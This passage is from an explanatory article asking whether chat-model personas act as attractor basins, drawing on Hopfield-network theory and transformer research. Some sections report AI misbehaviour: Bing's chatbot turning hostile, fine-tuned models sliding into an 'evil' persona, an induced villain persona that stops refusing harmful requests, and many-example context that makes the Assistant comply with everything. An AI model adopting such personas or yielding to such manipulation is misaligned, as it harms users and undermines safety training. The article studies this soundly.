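# Can the personas of chat models be understood as attractor basins?

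## What is a persona in a chat model, and who says that personas are basins?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude usually speak as one steady character, helpful and fairly even in tone whatever the subject. That character can shift over a long conversation, and some prompts replace it within a single message. Since 2023 several writers have called such a character an attractor, a term from the mathematics of changing systems for a state that a system settles into and returns to after a push. Other researchers treat character as a position on a set of sliding scales, or as the model's running estimate of who is supposed to be speaking. These views overlap a good deal, but they differ on what should happen when somebody pushes a model out of character and then stops.

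### How a chat model produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The text the network takes in at each step is its context, which in a chat includes the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any standing instructions from the developer.

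Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it calculates, until it is good at predicting the text in a vast collection of books, web pages and code. The result is a base model, which continues any document in whatever voice the document suggests. Predicting text well requires some model of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job. A sensible continuation depends on what each of them wants. In post-training, developers turn the base model into a chat model by training it further on conversations, reinforcing the replies they prefer, until it answers as a helpful Assistant. In 2021, Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant from a base model without further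 training, by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

As the network processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. One of these lists, the residual stream, runs through the whole network for each token, and every layer reads it and adds to it until it yields a prediction. Each layer also stores a key for the token, which works like an index entry, and a value, which holds the content filed under that entry. The network looks up these keys and values, together called the KV cache, when it processes later tokens, so earlier parts of a conversation shape the next word. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) count that in Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized open model, 64,000 separate channels feed the prediction at the 101st token, each carrying 128 numbers.

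The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation. If a character settles into anything in that time, it has to happen in the context and the activations, because nothing else changes.

### Personas and roles

A persona, as used here, is a stable, recognisable set of traits, values and ways of speaking that a model can show across many topics. The clearest example is the default Assistant, which shows the same patience and the same refusal to help with a crime whether the subject is tax or poetry. A role is a character that somebody tells the model to play, and it may leave the underlying persona unchanged. For example, a user who asks to interview Charles Darwin gets a role. Beckmann and Butlin hold that no Darwin persona exists, however convincing the interview. They cite Sturgeon, Africa and Black, who found that such historical roles leave a model's internal representation of what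 is true largely intact.

The same character name can refer to either of the two. In Beckmann and Butlin's example, when the Assistant merely plays Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, it still refuses harmful requests. When experimenters induce Voldemort more deeply, the model stops refusing, and its dispositions move towards those of a generally malicious persona. The cases differ in how much the model's unrelated behaviour changes.

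Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had to draw the distinction in practice because they wanted to measure activations while models were in character. They had a second model sort replies into three grades. In full role-play, the model never mentions being an AI. In partial role-play, it identifies as an AI but shows some of the character's attributes. In the lowest grade, it does not take on the role. Many roles close to ordinary assistant work produced partial role-play. For example, an unsteered model told to be a lawyer would typically present itself as a language model that could help with legal questions.

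### Attractors and basins

A marble dropped into an empty egg box rolls to the bottom of one of the cups and stops. The bottom of that cup is an attractor, and its basin is every spot from which a marble ends up there. After a nudge, the marble rolls back to the bottom, but a harder push takes it over the ridge into the next cup, where it stays.

Staying put is weak evidence for an attractor. A marble on a flat table stays where it is left until something pushes it, but unlike a marble in a cup, it does not roll back afterward, and marbles set down in different places stay in different places. Better evidence is that many starting points lead to the same end and that the system undoes small pushes by itself. Hopfield networks, a classic mathematical model of memory, behave this way, with stored memories as the attractors.

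### How the idea reached chat models

In the essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued that language models didn't fit any of the categories AI theorists had devised, such as the oracle, which answers questions. *Janus Simulators*, an account of the essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dates it to September 2022, just before ChatGPT. Janus compared the model to a law of physics and its characters to the things that law governs. On this view, the model has no character of its own and can produce a physician or a conspiracy theorist depending on the prompt, which leaves little room for stable characters.

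Attractors entered the discussion two months later, at first to describe wording. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) described odd behaviour in text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. Asked whether bugs are real, the model gave nearly the same evasive answer every time. The experimenter then changed words in the middle of the answer and let the model continue, always taking the most probable token. After most changes, the text accommodated the new words, wandered for about a sentence, and returned to the same ending, that each individual must decide whether bugs are real. One larger change diverted it from this ending. *Mysteries of mode collapse* defines attractors as "states that generated trajectories reliably converge to despite perturbations to the initial state", and reports none like these in the base model. Disturbing the text and seeing whether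 it returns is the right kind of test, but here the text returned only to a stock phrase, which is much less than a character.

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) applied the word to characters. The claimed effect, named after Nintendo's Luigi and his ill-natured counterpart Waluigi, is that training a model to have a good property makes the opposite property easier to bring out. Nardo gave several reasons. Texts that state a rule often go on to show people breaking it. Describing a character takes a lot of information, but describing its opposite then takes little more. Stories that introduce a hero also tend to include a villain.

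Nardo then made a separate conjecture, that waluigis are attractor states. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) distinguishes the two claims and calls the second the Waluigi Collapse Conjecture. Nardo's argument treats the model's output as a weighted mixture of all the characters that fit the text so far. A polite character would almost never write a rude reply, so one rude reply removes it from the mixture, but a polite reply doesn't remove the rude character, who may be pretending. The mixture can therefore shift from polite to rude but not back, and a long enough conversation ends with the waluigi. Nardo cited transcripts in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, turned hostile and never turned friendly again. People had collected those transcripts because the chatbot behaved badly, so they would probably show few recoveries even if recoveries were common.

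Commenters found a flaw in the argument. If a luigi always writes "A", a waluigi writes "A" or "B" with equal chance, and the two start at even odds, then every "A" doubles the odds in favour of the luigi, and the chance of ever seeing a "B" is 50%, not 100%. Another commenter partly rescued the conjecture by pointing out that a model's context is finite. If it covers only ten tokens, the waluigi's probability can never fall below 1 in 1,025, because older evidence drops out of the context. If a waluigi also writes only "B" after its first "B", the model eventually collapses into the waluigi and the luigi never recovers. Nardo conceded that the transitions were not inevitable and wondered whether "attractor" was the right word. The doubt was reasonable, because the post describes a state that is easy to enter and hard to leave, but doesn't describe the model returning to that state after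 a small push.

By 2025, writers were using the vocabulary of basins casually. *On the functional self of LLMs* (2025), a proposal for a research programme, says that over the course of post-training models "start to fall into consistent persona basins", and it lists the search for attractors in the space of personas as one way to frame the problem, but it does not measure a basin. Its main question is whether a model has a deeper character that persists under the Assistant. It allows that a model may instead be "personas all the way down", and says that in that case current alignment training is probably shallow and jailbreaks will be fundamentally hard to prevent.

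The later paper *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) connects the idea with persona drift, a model's gradual movement away from its default persona during a conversation. It draws on an argument by the blogger nostalgebraist that developers never fully specified the Assistant, so the model fills the gaps from its training data. On this reading, when there is no human partner, the Assistant converges on whatever mode training reinforced most.

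### Beckmann and Butlin's hypothesis

Beckmann and Butlin stated the claim most carefully. They ask what should count as a single mind if there are minds in language models. Characters would be easier to count if they occupied separate regions than if they shaded into one another. They build up to these regions through a series of hypotheses. The first is about persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that each track and control a character trait. They propose that a model's position along such a direction shapes its behaviour in most, if not all, contexts. The second hypothesis is that these vectors together form a persona space, in which a model's overall character is a location.

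The third hypothesis is the one at issue. They propose that there are "stable regions (or basins of attraction) in persona space", each of which matches a coherent profile of dispositions, and they call these profiles personas. They say the key claim is discreteness, meaning that persona space has natural boundaries. Moving within a region is something like a change of mood, while crossing a boundary is a change of character. A region counts as a basin to the extent that it is "privileged", meaning that the model tends to converge on it, and "sticky", meaning that the model resists leaving it. For a genuine persona, they also require that the region govern a broad and coherent range of behaviour across unrelated subjects.

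They see partial evidence for at least three basins:

- The Assistant, the candidate they are most confident about. Post-training aims at this region, and in the conversation they examine the model left it only under pressure from the user.
- An "evil" persona, which appears in emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Different harmful datasets lead to much the same place, and a model that has arrived there is hard to steer back.
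- "Aura", a persona that claims to be conscious. The name comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who keeps receiving emails from people convinced that they have met such an entity in a chat model.

The evidence that personas are basins is uneven. The Assistant gives way only under pressure, but this doesn't show that it is a basin, because the marble on the flat table also moves only when pushed. Convergence from different datasets is better evidence, but it concerns changes to the weights, and a basin in training may not be a basin in conversation. For Aura, Beckmann and Butlin cite a conversation from Lu and colleagues in which the activations move away from the Assistant and then hover within a range. The experimenters could suppress the Aura-like behaviour by holding the activations near the Assistant's usual values. This shows that the location of the activations affects behaviour,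 but not whether the model would have gone back, or stayed, if left alone. Beckmann and Butlin themselves describe persona regions as not yet confirmed.

### The alternatives

Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic explain the same characters through probability. In their persona selection model, pre-training leaves a network with a distribution over personas, which includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example then serves as evidence, shifting weight toward the hypotheses that make the Assistant's reply more likely. This explains some strange results. For example, a language model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, presumably because people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century.

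Post-training narrows the distribution over personas but does not reduce it to a single persona. *The Persona Selection Model* explicitly does not claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona in every context, because the conversation supplies further evidence about which persona it is. If a user fills the context with examples of the Assistant agreeing to harmful requests, the examples become overwhelming evidence that this Assistant agrees to everything. The explanation does not include a restoring pull, and a persona lasts as long as the evidence favours it. The persona selection model does not rule out basins, because a distribution can have several separate peaks, and Beckmann and Butlin cite it in support of their Assistant basin.

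Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. In one of their tests, a user's message says that a coin toss will decide between a pleasant task and a plan to poison a city's water, and stops just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with the pleasant outcome 88% of the time and the poisoning outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing, which does not fit neatly with the idea that it is one character among many in a neutral simulation.

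According to the closely related belief-updating account, the context is evidence about which persona should speak, and the model uses this evidence much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, prescribes.

The remaining alternative treats personas as points on continuous scales, with no boundaries between them. Nardo's post sketches this view with a profile that scores ChatGPT +0.8 for politeness, +0.4 for political liberalism and −0.2 for deceit. The closest to a measured version is Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, the direction from the average of many played roles to the default Assistant. They use it to gauge how far a model's current persona is from its trained default, which is a matter of degree. But they also write that post-training steers the model towards a "region" and only loosely tethers it there, so their wording does not wholly fit either this view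 or the view that personas are separate. Beckmann and Butlin accept that if persona space turned out to be smooth, any line drawn around Aura would be arbitrary, and the simulators view, with its fleeting characters, might be right.

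## How does an attractor network work?

An attractor network is a set of simple units that feed their outputs back to one another until they settle into a stable pattern. The best-known kind is the Hopfield network, which Hopfield (1982) presented in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* as a memory that retrieves a whole item from a fragment. His example was a journal reference that an ideal memory could recover from "Vannier, (1941)", even though this misspells the author's name, Wannier. Dehghani (2026) notes in *Memory as an Energy Landscape* that other researchers had already built associative memories and networks with feedback loops. Hopfield combined the two in a form that physicists could analyse. In his network, recall works like a marble rolling downhill, with each memory at the bottom of its own valley.

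### Units, weights and updates

Each unit has the value +1 or −1, written + or −. A pattern gives every unit a value, so eight units can form 256 patterns.

Every pair of units has a weight between them. A positive weight pushes the two units towards the same value, and a negative weight pushes them towards opposite values. The weights are symmetric, so unit 3 affects unit 5 as strongly as unit 5 affects unit 3. No unit has a weight to itself.

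The Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, sets the weights from the stored patterns. For each pattern, the rule adds 1 to the weight between two units if they have the same value in that pattern, and subtracts 1 if they have different values. In symbols, wᵢⱼ = Σ xᵢxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the values of units i and j in one pattern and the sum runs over all the patterns. Because each weight combines contributions from every pattern, no weight holds a readable copy of any pattern.

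Recall can begin from any state, such as a damaged version of a pattern. The network updates one unit at a time. To update a unit, it multiplies every other unit's value by the weight connecting the two, and adds up the results to get the unit's input. The unit becomes + if its input is positive and − if it is negative. Recall ends when no update would change any unit.

### Repairing a damaged pattern

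Suppose a network of eight units stores the patterns A, B and C. The last row of the table is a blend of all three, in which each unit takes the majority value.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| B | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
| C | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Majority blend | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |

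Units 1 and 2 have the same value in A and C but different values in B, so the weight between them is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1. Units 1 and 8 differ in all three patterns, so their weight is −3. The weights from unit 1 to units 2 through 8 are +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1 and −3.

Flipping the first unit of A gives the state (−,+,+,+,−,−,−,−). When unit 1 is updated, its input is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, which is positive, so the unit returns to + and the network is back in A. The network stays there because every unit's input in A has the same sign as the unit's value.

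The order of the updates matters, however. In the damaged state, unit 8 has an input of +1, although its value in A is −. If the network updates unit 8 before unit 1, unit 8 flips to +, and the network settles in (−,+,+,+,−,−,−,+), which is not a stored pattern. None of the other six units would change, so the damaged state can lead to either A or this other state, depending on whether the network updates unit 1 or unit 8 first.

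### Why the network settles

To prove that this kind of network must come to rest, Hopfield gave every state a number called its energy. The formula is E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where sᵢ and sⱼ are the current values of two units, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum counts each pair once. A pair lowers the energy when its values fit its weight and raises it when they don't.

Flipping unit i affects only the pairs that include it. Together those pairs contribute −sᵢhᵢ to the energy, where hᵢ is the unit's input, so a flip changes the energy by 2sᵢhᵢ. The rule flips a unit only when its value and its input have opposite signs, which makes sᵢhᵢ negative, so every flip lowers the energy. In the example, the damaged version of A has an energy of −10 and A itself has −20. Because the network has finitely many states, its energy can't keep falling forever, and it eventually reaches a state where no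 single flip would lower the energy.

The proof holds only if units update one at a time. For example, if two units joined by a weight of −1 are both at + and update at once, both flip to −, then back to +, and so on indefinitely. If one updates first, it flips to − and the pair is stable.

The proof also requires symmetric weights, but a network can settle without them. Hopfield ran a network of 30 units with random weights that differed in the two directions between each pair of units. The most common result was still a stable state, and for a typical set of weights, 50 different starting states all led to the same two or three end states. Occasionally the network alternated between two states or wandered chaotically within a small region.

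### Stable states that nobody stored

The proof guarantees that the network reaches the bottom of some valley, but that valley may not hold a stored pattern. In the majority blend, the inputs are +9 for unit 1, +1 for each of units 2, 3 and 5, −1 for each of units 4, 6 and 7, and −9 for unit 8. Every input has the same sign as its unit's value, so the blend is stable. It matches each of A, B and C in six of eight places but was never stored. Such attractors are called spurious states.

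The blend is a shallower valley than a stored pattern. Its energy is −12, and six of its units have inputs of only 1 in size, compared with 5 for every unit of A. But the network has more blends than stored patterns. Because the update rule treats + and − alike, the mirror image of each stored pattern, with every value reversed, is also stable. Applying the majority rule to the three patterns, with any of them replaced by its mirror image, also gives a stable blend. Of the 256 states, 14 are stable: the 3 stored patterns, their 3 mirror images and 8 blends.

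### How large a basin is

A practical way to measure the size of a pattern's basin is to count how many units can be flipped before recall fails. If the eight-unit network stores only A, it repairs any three flipped units, whatever the order of updates. If it stores A and B, it is certain to repair only one flipped unit, because some pairs of errors leave the state as close to the mirror image of B as to A. If it stores all three patterns, the result depends on the order of updates even when only one unit is flipped.

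Hopfield measured basins in a network of 30 units that stored five random patterns, and he counted their mirror images as memories too. When he flipped up to five units, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time. The success rate fell smoothly as he flipped more units, reaching 20% at twelve, about twice what chance would give. When he started the network from random states, about 85% of runs ended in a memory, 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning, and 5% ended very close to a memory. Some memories attracted 20 times as many runs as others, so even patterns stored in the same way can have basins of very different sizes.

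Mathematicians have no complete formula for the size of a basin. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) explains that a full calculation would have to follow the network's path through time, which nobody had managed even for the standard Hopfield model. Researchers mostly measure it as Hopfield did, by damaging patterns and watching where the network goes.

### Capacity

Each unit's input has a part from the pattern being recalled and a part, called crosstalk, from all the other stored patterns. In a network of 1,000 units storing 138 random patterns, the recalled pattern contributes 999 in the right direction. The other patterns partly cancel one another, so the crosstalk is typically about 370 in either direction. For three or four units in a thousand, it is strong enough to reverse the sign of the input. But each unit that flips to the wrong value weakens the recalled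 pattern's contribution to the other units' inputs, which causes further errors.

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, calculated how many patterns a network can store before this feedback makes recall fail. For random patterns in a very large network, the limit is about 0.138 patterns per unit. At the limit, the network still recalls each pattern with about 1.5% of its units wrong. Just beyond it, the stable states near the stored patterns vanish, and the network settles into states that don't identify any stored pattern.

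The decline is less abrupt in small networks. Hopfield's network of 100 units almost always held five random patterns exactly. With fifteen patterns, about half were recalled with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into something quite different. With 500 patterns, none was stable. New patterns damage old ones, so overloading the network destroys the whole memory, not just the latest additions. Hopfield avoided this by keeping each weight between -3 and 3. The network then kept recent patterns and lost the oldest.

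Amit and colleagues found that the stored patterns are the deepest valleys only up to about 0.05 patterns per unit, well below the limit of 0.138. Above 0.05, the deepest valleys are states that don't noticeably resemble any stored pattern. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, report that these extra states mainly narrow the basins of the stored patterns, until at the limit they make the whole memory fail. Blends of three patterns are stable only below about 0.03. As load increases, the network therefore goes from making recognisable mixtures of stored patterns to making states that resemble none of them.

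Despite these limits, the eight-unit network can store 0.375 patterns per unit and still have stable blends because A, B and C are not random. Any two of them agree in exactly four of their eight places, so when the network is in one stored pattern, the crosstalk from the others cancels almost completely.

The figure of 0.138 also applies only to the Hebbian rule, and only if a few recall errors are acceptable. According to Dehghani, other learning rules can approach one pattern per unit. If recall must be perfect, a Hebbian network of 1,000 units can store about 72 random patterns instead of 138.

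### Why similar patterns interfere

Two patterns that agree on most units are hard to keep apart. Between a unit on which they differ and one on which they agree, one pattern adds 1 to the weight and the other subtracts 1, so the contributions cancel. The units on which the patterns agree therefore don't affect which of the two the network settles into. That depends only on the few units on which they differ.

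Hopfield tested this by storing seven random patterns in 100 units and adding an eighth that closely resembled one of the seven. When the two similar patterns differed in 30 places, both were usually stable. When they differed in 20, the network usually kept two separate valleys, but their lowest points had moved away from the stored patterns. When they differed in 10, the two valleys often merged into one. These results fit the relative sizes of the signal and the crosstalk. With 30 places of difference, the two similar patterns give each differing unit a signal of 58, against typical crosstalk of about 24 from the other six. With 10 places of difference, the signal is only 18, which is less than the typical crosstalk.

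For the same reason, the features that similar patterns share are more robust than the features that distinguish them. Horner and Kühn describe work by Virasoro on networks that store families of closely similar patterns. Random damage to the weights first removes the information about which member of a family a pattern is, and only heavier damage removes the information about the family. Horner and Kühn compare this with prosopagnosia, a condition in which people can tell that they are looking at a face but not whose face it is.

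### Isolated and continuous attractors

The attractors of a Hopfield network are isolated points, but an attractor can also be continuous, such as a line, a ring or a surface. The bottom of a level gutter is a continuous attractor for a marble. A marble pushed up the side rolls back to the bottom, but one pushed along the gutter stays wherever friction stops it.

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) reports that brains contain continuous attractors too. Some cells in a rodent's brain track which way its head is pointing, and their joint activity lies on a ring, with one position for each direction. The circuit corrects disturbances that move the activity off the ring but not those that move it along the ring, so noise accumulates and the activity slowly drifts. Experimenters have seen similar drift in the brain activity of monkeys that had to remember a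 location for a few seconds, and the drift predicted the monkeys' mistakes.

Isolated attractors don't drift this way, because they correct small errors in every direction. Continuous attractors are also fragile. A marble can rest anywhere along a gutter only if the gutter is exactly level. If the gutter has slight dips, the marble ends up in one of them. Khona and Fiete explain that a continuous attractor likewise depends on a precise symmetry or balance in the network's weights. If the weights of a ring lose enough symmetry, the ring breaks up into separate stable points.

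A single system can combine a line attractor with isolated attractors. In some models of decision-making, incoming evidence moves the state gradually along a line, and small movements are reversible. Farther along, the line ends and the state moves quickly into one of two isolated attractors, where later evidence has little effect.

This makes it harder to choose between describing personas as basins and describing them as points on a scale, because a system can actively resist most disturbances and still have a continuous range of stable states.

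### Modern Hopfield networks

The limits of the classical network come largely from its energy function. Let the overlap between a state and a pattern be the number of units on which they agree minus the number on which they differ. Apart from a constant, the energy is minus half the sum of the squared overlaps. Pattern A has overlaps of 8, 0 and 0 with the three stored patterns, so its squares add up to 64. The majority blend has overlaps of 4, 4 and 4, so its squares add up to 48. Changing the blend's second unit would move it closer to B, with overlaps of 2, 6 and 2, but the sum would fall to 44. The energy would therefore rise, so the network stays in the blend.

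With fourth powers instead of squares, the blend scores 768 and the altered state scores 1,328, so the network can now lower its energy by leaving the blend. Its next change takes it to B, which scores 4,096, though it may end in A or C if a different unit updates first. The damaged version of A also returns to A, whatever the order of updates. A sharper function lets the best match outweigh several partial matches.

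Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield introduced energies of this kind in 2016, and networks that use them are called modern Hopfield networks or dense associative memories. With fourth powers, capacity grows as the cube of the number of units. According to *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues, 2020), Demircigil and colleagues later used an exponential function and reached a capacity of 2 to the power of half the number of units. For 100 units, that is about a million billion patterns, compared with about 14 for the classical network.

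At that extreme, each pattern is stable but its basin has shrunk to nothing, so the network can't repair a damaged pattern. Well below capacity, the basins can be very large, according to *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*. The extra capacity also requires more storage, because a straightforward version has to keep every pattern separately, whereas the classical network adds them all into one fixed set of weights.

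Khona and Fiete describe another way to get many stable states, which is to combine several small attractor networks, or modules, that each have their own stable states. Ten modules with ten states each have ten billion combinations, and suitable connections between the modules can make a very large number of them stable. But the modules determine which combinations exist, so a designer cannot store ten billion arbitrary patterns.

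### The link to attention

Ramsauer and colleagues built a modern Hopfield network whose units can have any value, not only +1 or −1. To update its state, the network scores how well the current state matches each stored pattern, then multiplies each score by a number β that controls how much the best match outweighs the others. The softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1, with higher scores getting disproportionately larger weights. The new state is the weighted average of the stored patterns, X softmax(βXᵀξ), where ξ is the current state and the columns of X are the stored patterns.

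The transformer, the type of neural network behind most chat models, uses almost the same formula in its attention step. For each token it processes, the model computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with the keys of the tokens in its context. Softmax turns the comparisons into percentages, and the output is an average of the tokens' values, weighted by those percentages. If the query is the current state, the keys are the stored patterns and β is one divided by the square root of the number of entries in a key, attention is a single update of the Hopfield network followed by one further multiplication. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states that a single attention head matches the network exactly if the learned transformations that produce queries, keys and values leave their inputs unchanged, which they don't in a real transformer.

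The stored patterns in this comparison are the keys of the tokens in the current context, not characters the model learned in training. The formula alone therefore doesn't imply that personas are attractors.

### Why one step is not enough

An attractor is where a system settles when it applies its rule repeatedly. A minimal example has two stored patterns, the numbers +1 and −1. With β set to 2, a start at 0.1 gives the two patterns shares of about 60% and 40%, so the first update moves the state to 0.20. Later updates move it to 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and it settles near 0.96. A start at −0.1 settles near −0.96. The two runs are still close together after one step, so it takes repeated updates to see that they began in different basins.

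With β set to 0.5, the same two patterns have no basins of their own, and every starting point leads to 0, their average. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that in larger networks, a pattern that differs enough from the others gets its own stable state, and a group of similar patterns can share one near their average. If no pattern stands out, the only stable state is close to the average of them all.

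They also prove that one update is enough to get very close to a well-separated pattern. They wanted this property because a layer in a deep network runs only once on each input. However, an update can clean up its input without an attractor. Khona and Fiete note that a network without feedback can correct errors in a few steps. But it can't keep its state once the input is gone, because that requires feeding its output back in as input.

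A transformer passes the output of an attention step to other operations and then to the next layer, which has different weights, rather than back into the same step. Dehghani concludes that attention can match a modern Hopfield update without making the whole transformer a Hopfield network. If a chat model has attractors, they must come from some larger loop, such as the one in which the model's earlier output becomes part of its input.

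### Four tests of an attractor account

Neuroscientists can rarely write down the equations of a brain circuit, so they look for attractors by watching what the circuit does. Khona and Fiete's criteria for doing this, together with the distinction between isolated and continuous attractors, lead to four tests that also make sense for a chat model.

1. Convergence from different starts: the system should end up in the same small set of states from many starting points. This is weak evidence if all the starts receive the same input, because the input may be what makes them alike. For example, activity in a monkey's motor cortex follows similar paths each time the monkey makes a practised arm movement, but so far the animals have mostly made a narrow range of movements.

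2. Return after a brief push: the system should undo a small disturbance by itself. The activity of the head-direction cells does this when it strays from its ring. Here too the input can mislead, since a circuit that merely follows a steady input will also recover from a disturbance, without any attractor of its own.

3. Persistence once the cause is gone: a state should outlast whatever put the system into it. The circuit that holds a fish's or a monkey's eyes in position continues to do so in the dark, after the command to move them has ended. The ring of head-direction states survives even in sleep. Khona and Fiete treat this as the indispensable test, because it separates states that a circuit maintains from states that its input imposes. Persistence also allows hysteresis, in which a system under the same present conditions can be in different states depending on its history. In a chat,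 the test is hard to apply because the messages that pushed the model remain in its context after the user stops pushing.

4. Separate states with boundaries: small pushes should fail and larger ones should carry the system into a different stable state, with few resting places in between. In one set of experiments, mice had to remember for about a second which of two responses to make, and activity in a region that plans movement went to one of two states. When experimenters disturbed that activity during the wait, the circuit either corrected the disturbance or jumped to the other state, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong response. On a continuous attractor, a push along the line would have left the activity somewhere in between, and a slightly larger push would have left it slightly farther along.

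## What in a chat model could behave like an attractor network?

A Hopfield network settles because it repeatedly applies one rule to its own output. Three processes in a chat model might do something similar.

| Process | State | What updates it | Input that keeps arriving | Same rule every time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage through the layers | The activations for one token | Each layer in turn | Keys and values of earlier tokens | No, each layer has its own weights |
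| Conversation | The text so far and its KV cache | The whole network, once per token | The user's messages | Yes |
| Training | The model's weights | Gradient descent, which nudges the weights to make the desired text more likely | Training examples | Yes |

### Activations passing through the layers

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its residual stream carries 4,096 numbers for each token. Every layer adds to the same numbers, so the layers look like successive steps in time.

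*Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) proposes that these steps pull related prompts together. Chytas and Singh gave the model 28 prompts, seven each about Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and The Lord of the Rings, with almost no keywords in common. At layer 24, the activations formed four groups. Other subjects formed groups at other depths, such as programming languages at layer 19 and works of literature at layer 18. Chytas and Singh explain this by proposing that the layers are contractive, meaning they bring any two points closer together. Repeating a single contractive rule leads every starting point to the same final point.

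They locate each attractor by averaging the activations of its sample prompts at the layer that best separates the groups of prompts. When they converted the Lord of the Rings average into words, the top results included "Tolkien" and "Auckland", a city in New Zealand, where the films were made. Subtracting the average for toxic comments at layer 16 cut a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, though the rewritten comments also kept less of the original wording. But an average can be useful in this way whether or not the layers move other activations towards it.

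Their evidence for a pull comes from fitting a separate contractive rule for each subject. Applied several times, the rule is meant to carry the activations from layer 0 to roughly where they are at layer 24. A contractive rule always has exactly one resting point, so the fit assumes an attractor and can't be evidence for one. Separate rules also don't explain how a single network could send different prompts to different resting points.

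In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) disturbed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They first recorded the model processing 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found the two directions along which the last token's activations varied most. They then ran the model on a line from the film *2001*, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations with points from a grid laid over those two directions, and tracked how the activations changed afterwards. The activations tended to return towards their usual path after a displacement at layer 7, 15 or 23, but often ended up far from it after one at layer 0 or 31.

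Fernando and Guitchounts call this behaviour "akin to a pseudo-attractor". Their caution is reasonable, because they tested only one prompt and acknowledge that such large jumps may not show how a model responds to subtler changes. The recovery also has a simpler possible explanation. Each layer adds information from the rest of the prompt, so if the earlier tokens are undisturbed, they keep supplying the information the last token needs to recover.

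A follow-up, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026), calculated how each layer of three models responds to very small changes in its input. At every depth, some changes grew, whereas a contractive layer would shrink them all. Growth was rarest in the middle layers of Llama, but even there it occurred in 17–30% of the independent modes of change. The calculation fed each layer one token at a time, so it omits any stability that comes from the surrounding text.

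Across all of Llama's layers together, small changes in only about seven of 4,096 directions had much effect on the final activations. Training produces most of this narrowing. An untrained version of another model, OLMo 3 7B, had about 326 such directions, and the trained version had about 42. A trained model is therefore insensitive to most small changes and very sensitive to a few, which could make its behaviour look stable even if it had no resting state.

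A single pass through the layers can also produce sharp boundaries. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports an experiment that gradually changed the activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another. The output barely changed for much of the way and then changed abruptly. Untrained models lacked these boundaries, which became sharper with more training and in larger models. Separate basins would produce a similar pattern, but the activations had no time to settle in a single pass, so a sharp boundary doesn't by itself show that a model has basins.

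### Why different layers are not repeated steps

A resting state is one that the update rule leaves unchanged. Layer 20 applies a different rule from layer 19, so activations that come together at layer 19 won't necessarily stay together. The process ends after the last layer, so an experimenter can't run it longer to see whether the activations have settled.

Some experimental language models repeat the same layers. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes a model with a core block of layers that it can apply any number of times. The core starts from random numbers and receives the input text again on every loop, because otherwise it can drift away from the input. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) studies a similar model, Huginn, and counts a token as settled once its activations change by less than 2% per loop. Tokens settled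 after different numbers of loops, and later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that many looped models settle into a cycle, in which the activations visit the same series of states on every pass.

These models have the repeated update that ordinary transformers lack, so their activations can have attractors in the strict sense. However, each resting point is the result of processing one token in one context, so it changes with each new token, while a persona would have to last through thousands of tokens.

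### Clustering without attraction

Similar inputs can produce similar activations without anything pulling the activations together. For example, any network that detects a document's subject will give similar results for two versions of the same document. Attraction requires more than this clustering, such as activations returning after a disturbance.

In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) studied clustering in a case close to personas. He used a 609-word document, mostly in Russian, that defines the identity of an AI agent called YAR, including its drives, memory and way of reasoning. He wrote seven paraphrases of it by hand and compared them with documents for seven other agents, such as a legal adviser and a fitness coach. For each document, he averaged the activations over all tokens at layers 8, 16 and 24. He then measured the cosine distance between these averages, which is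 0 when they point in the same direction.

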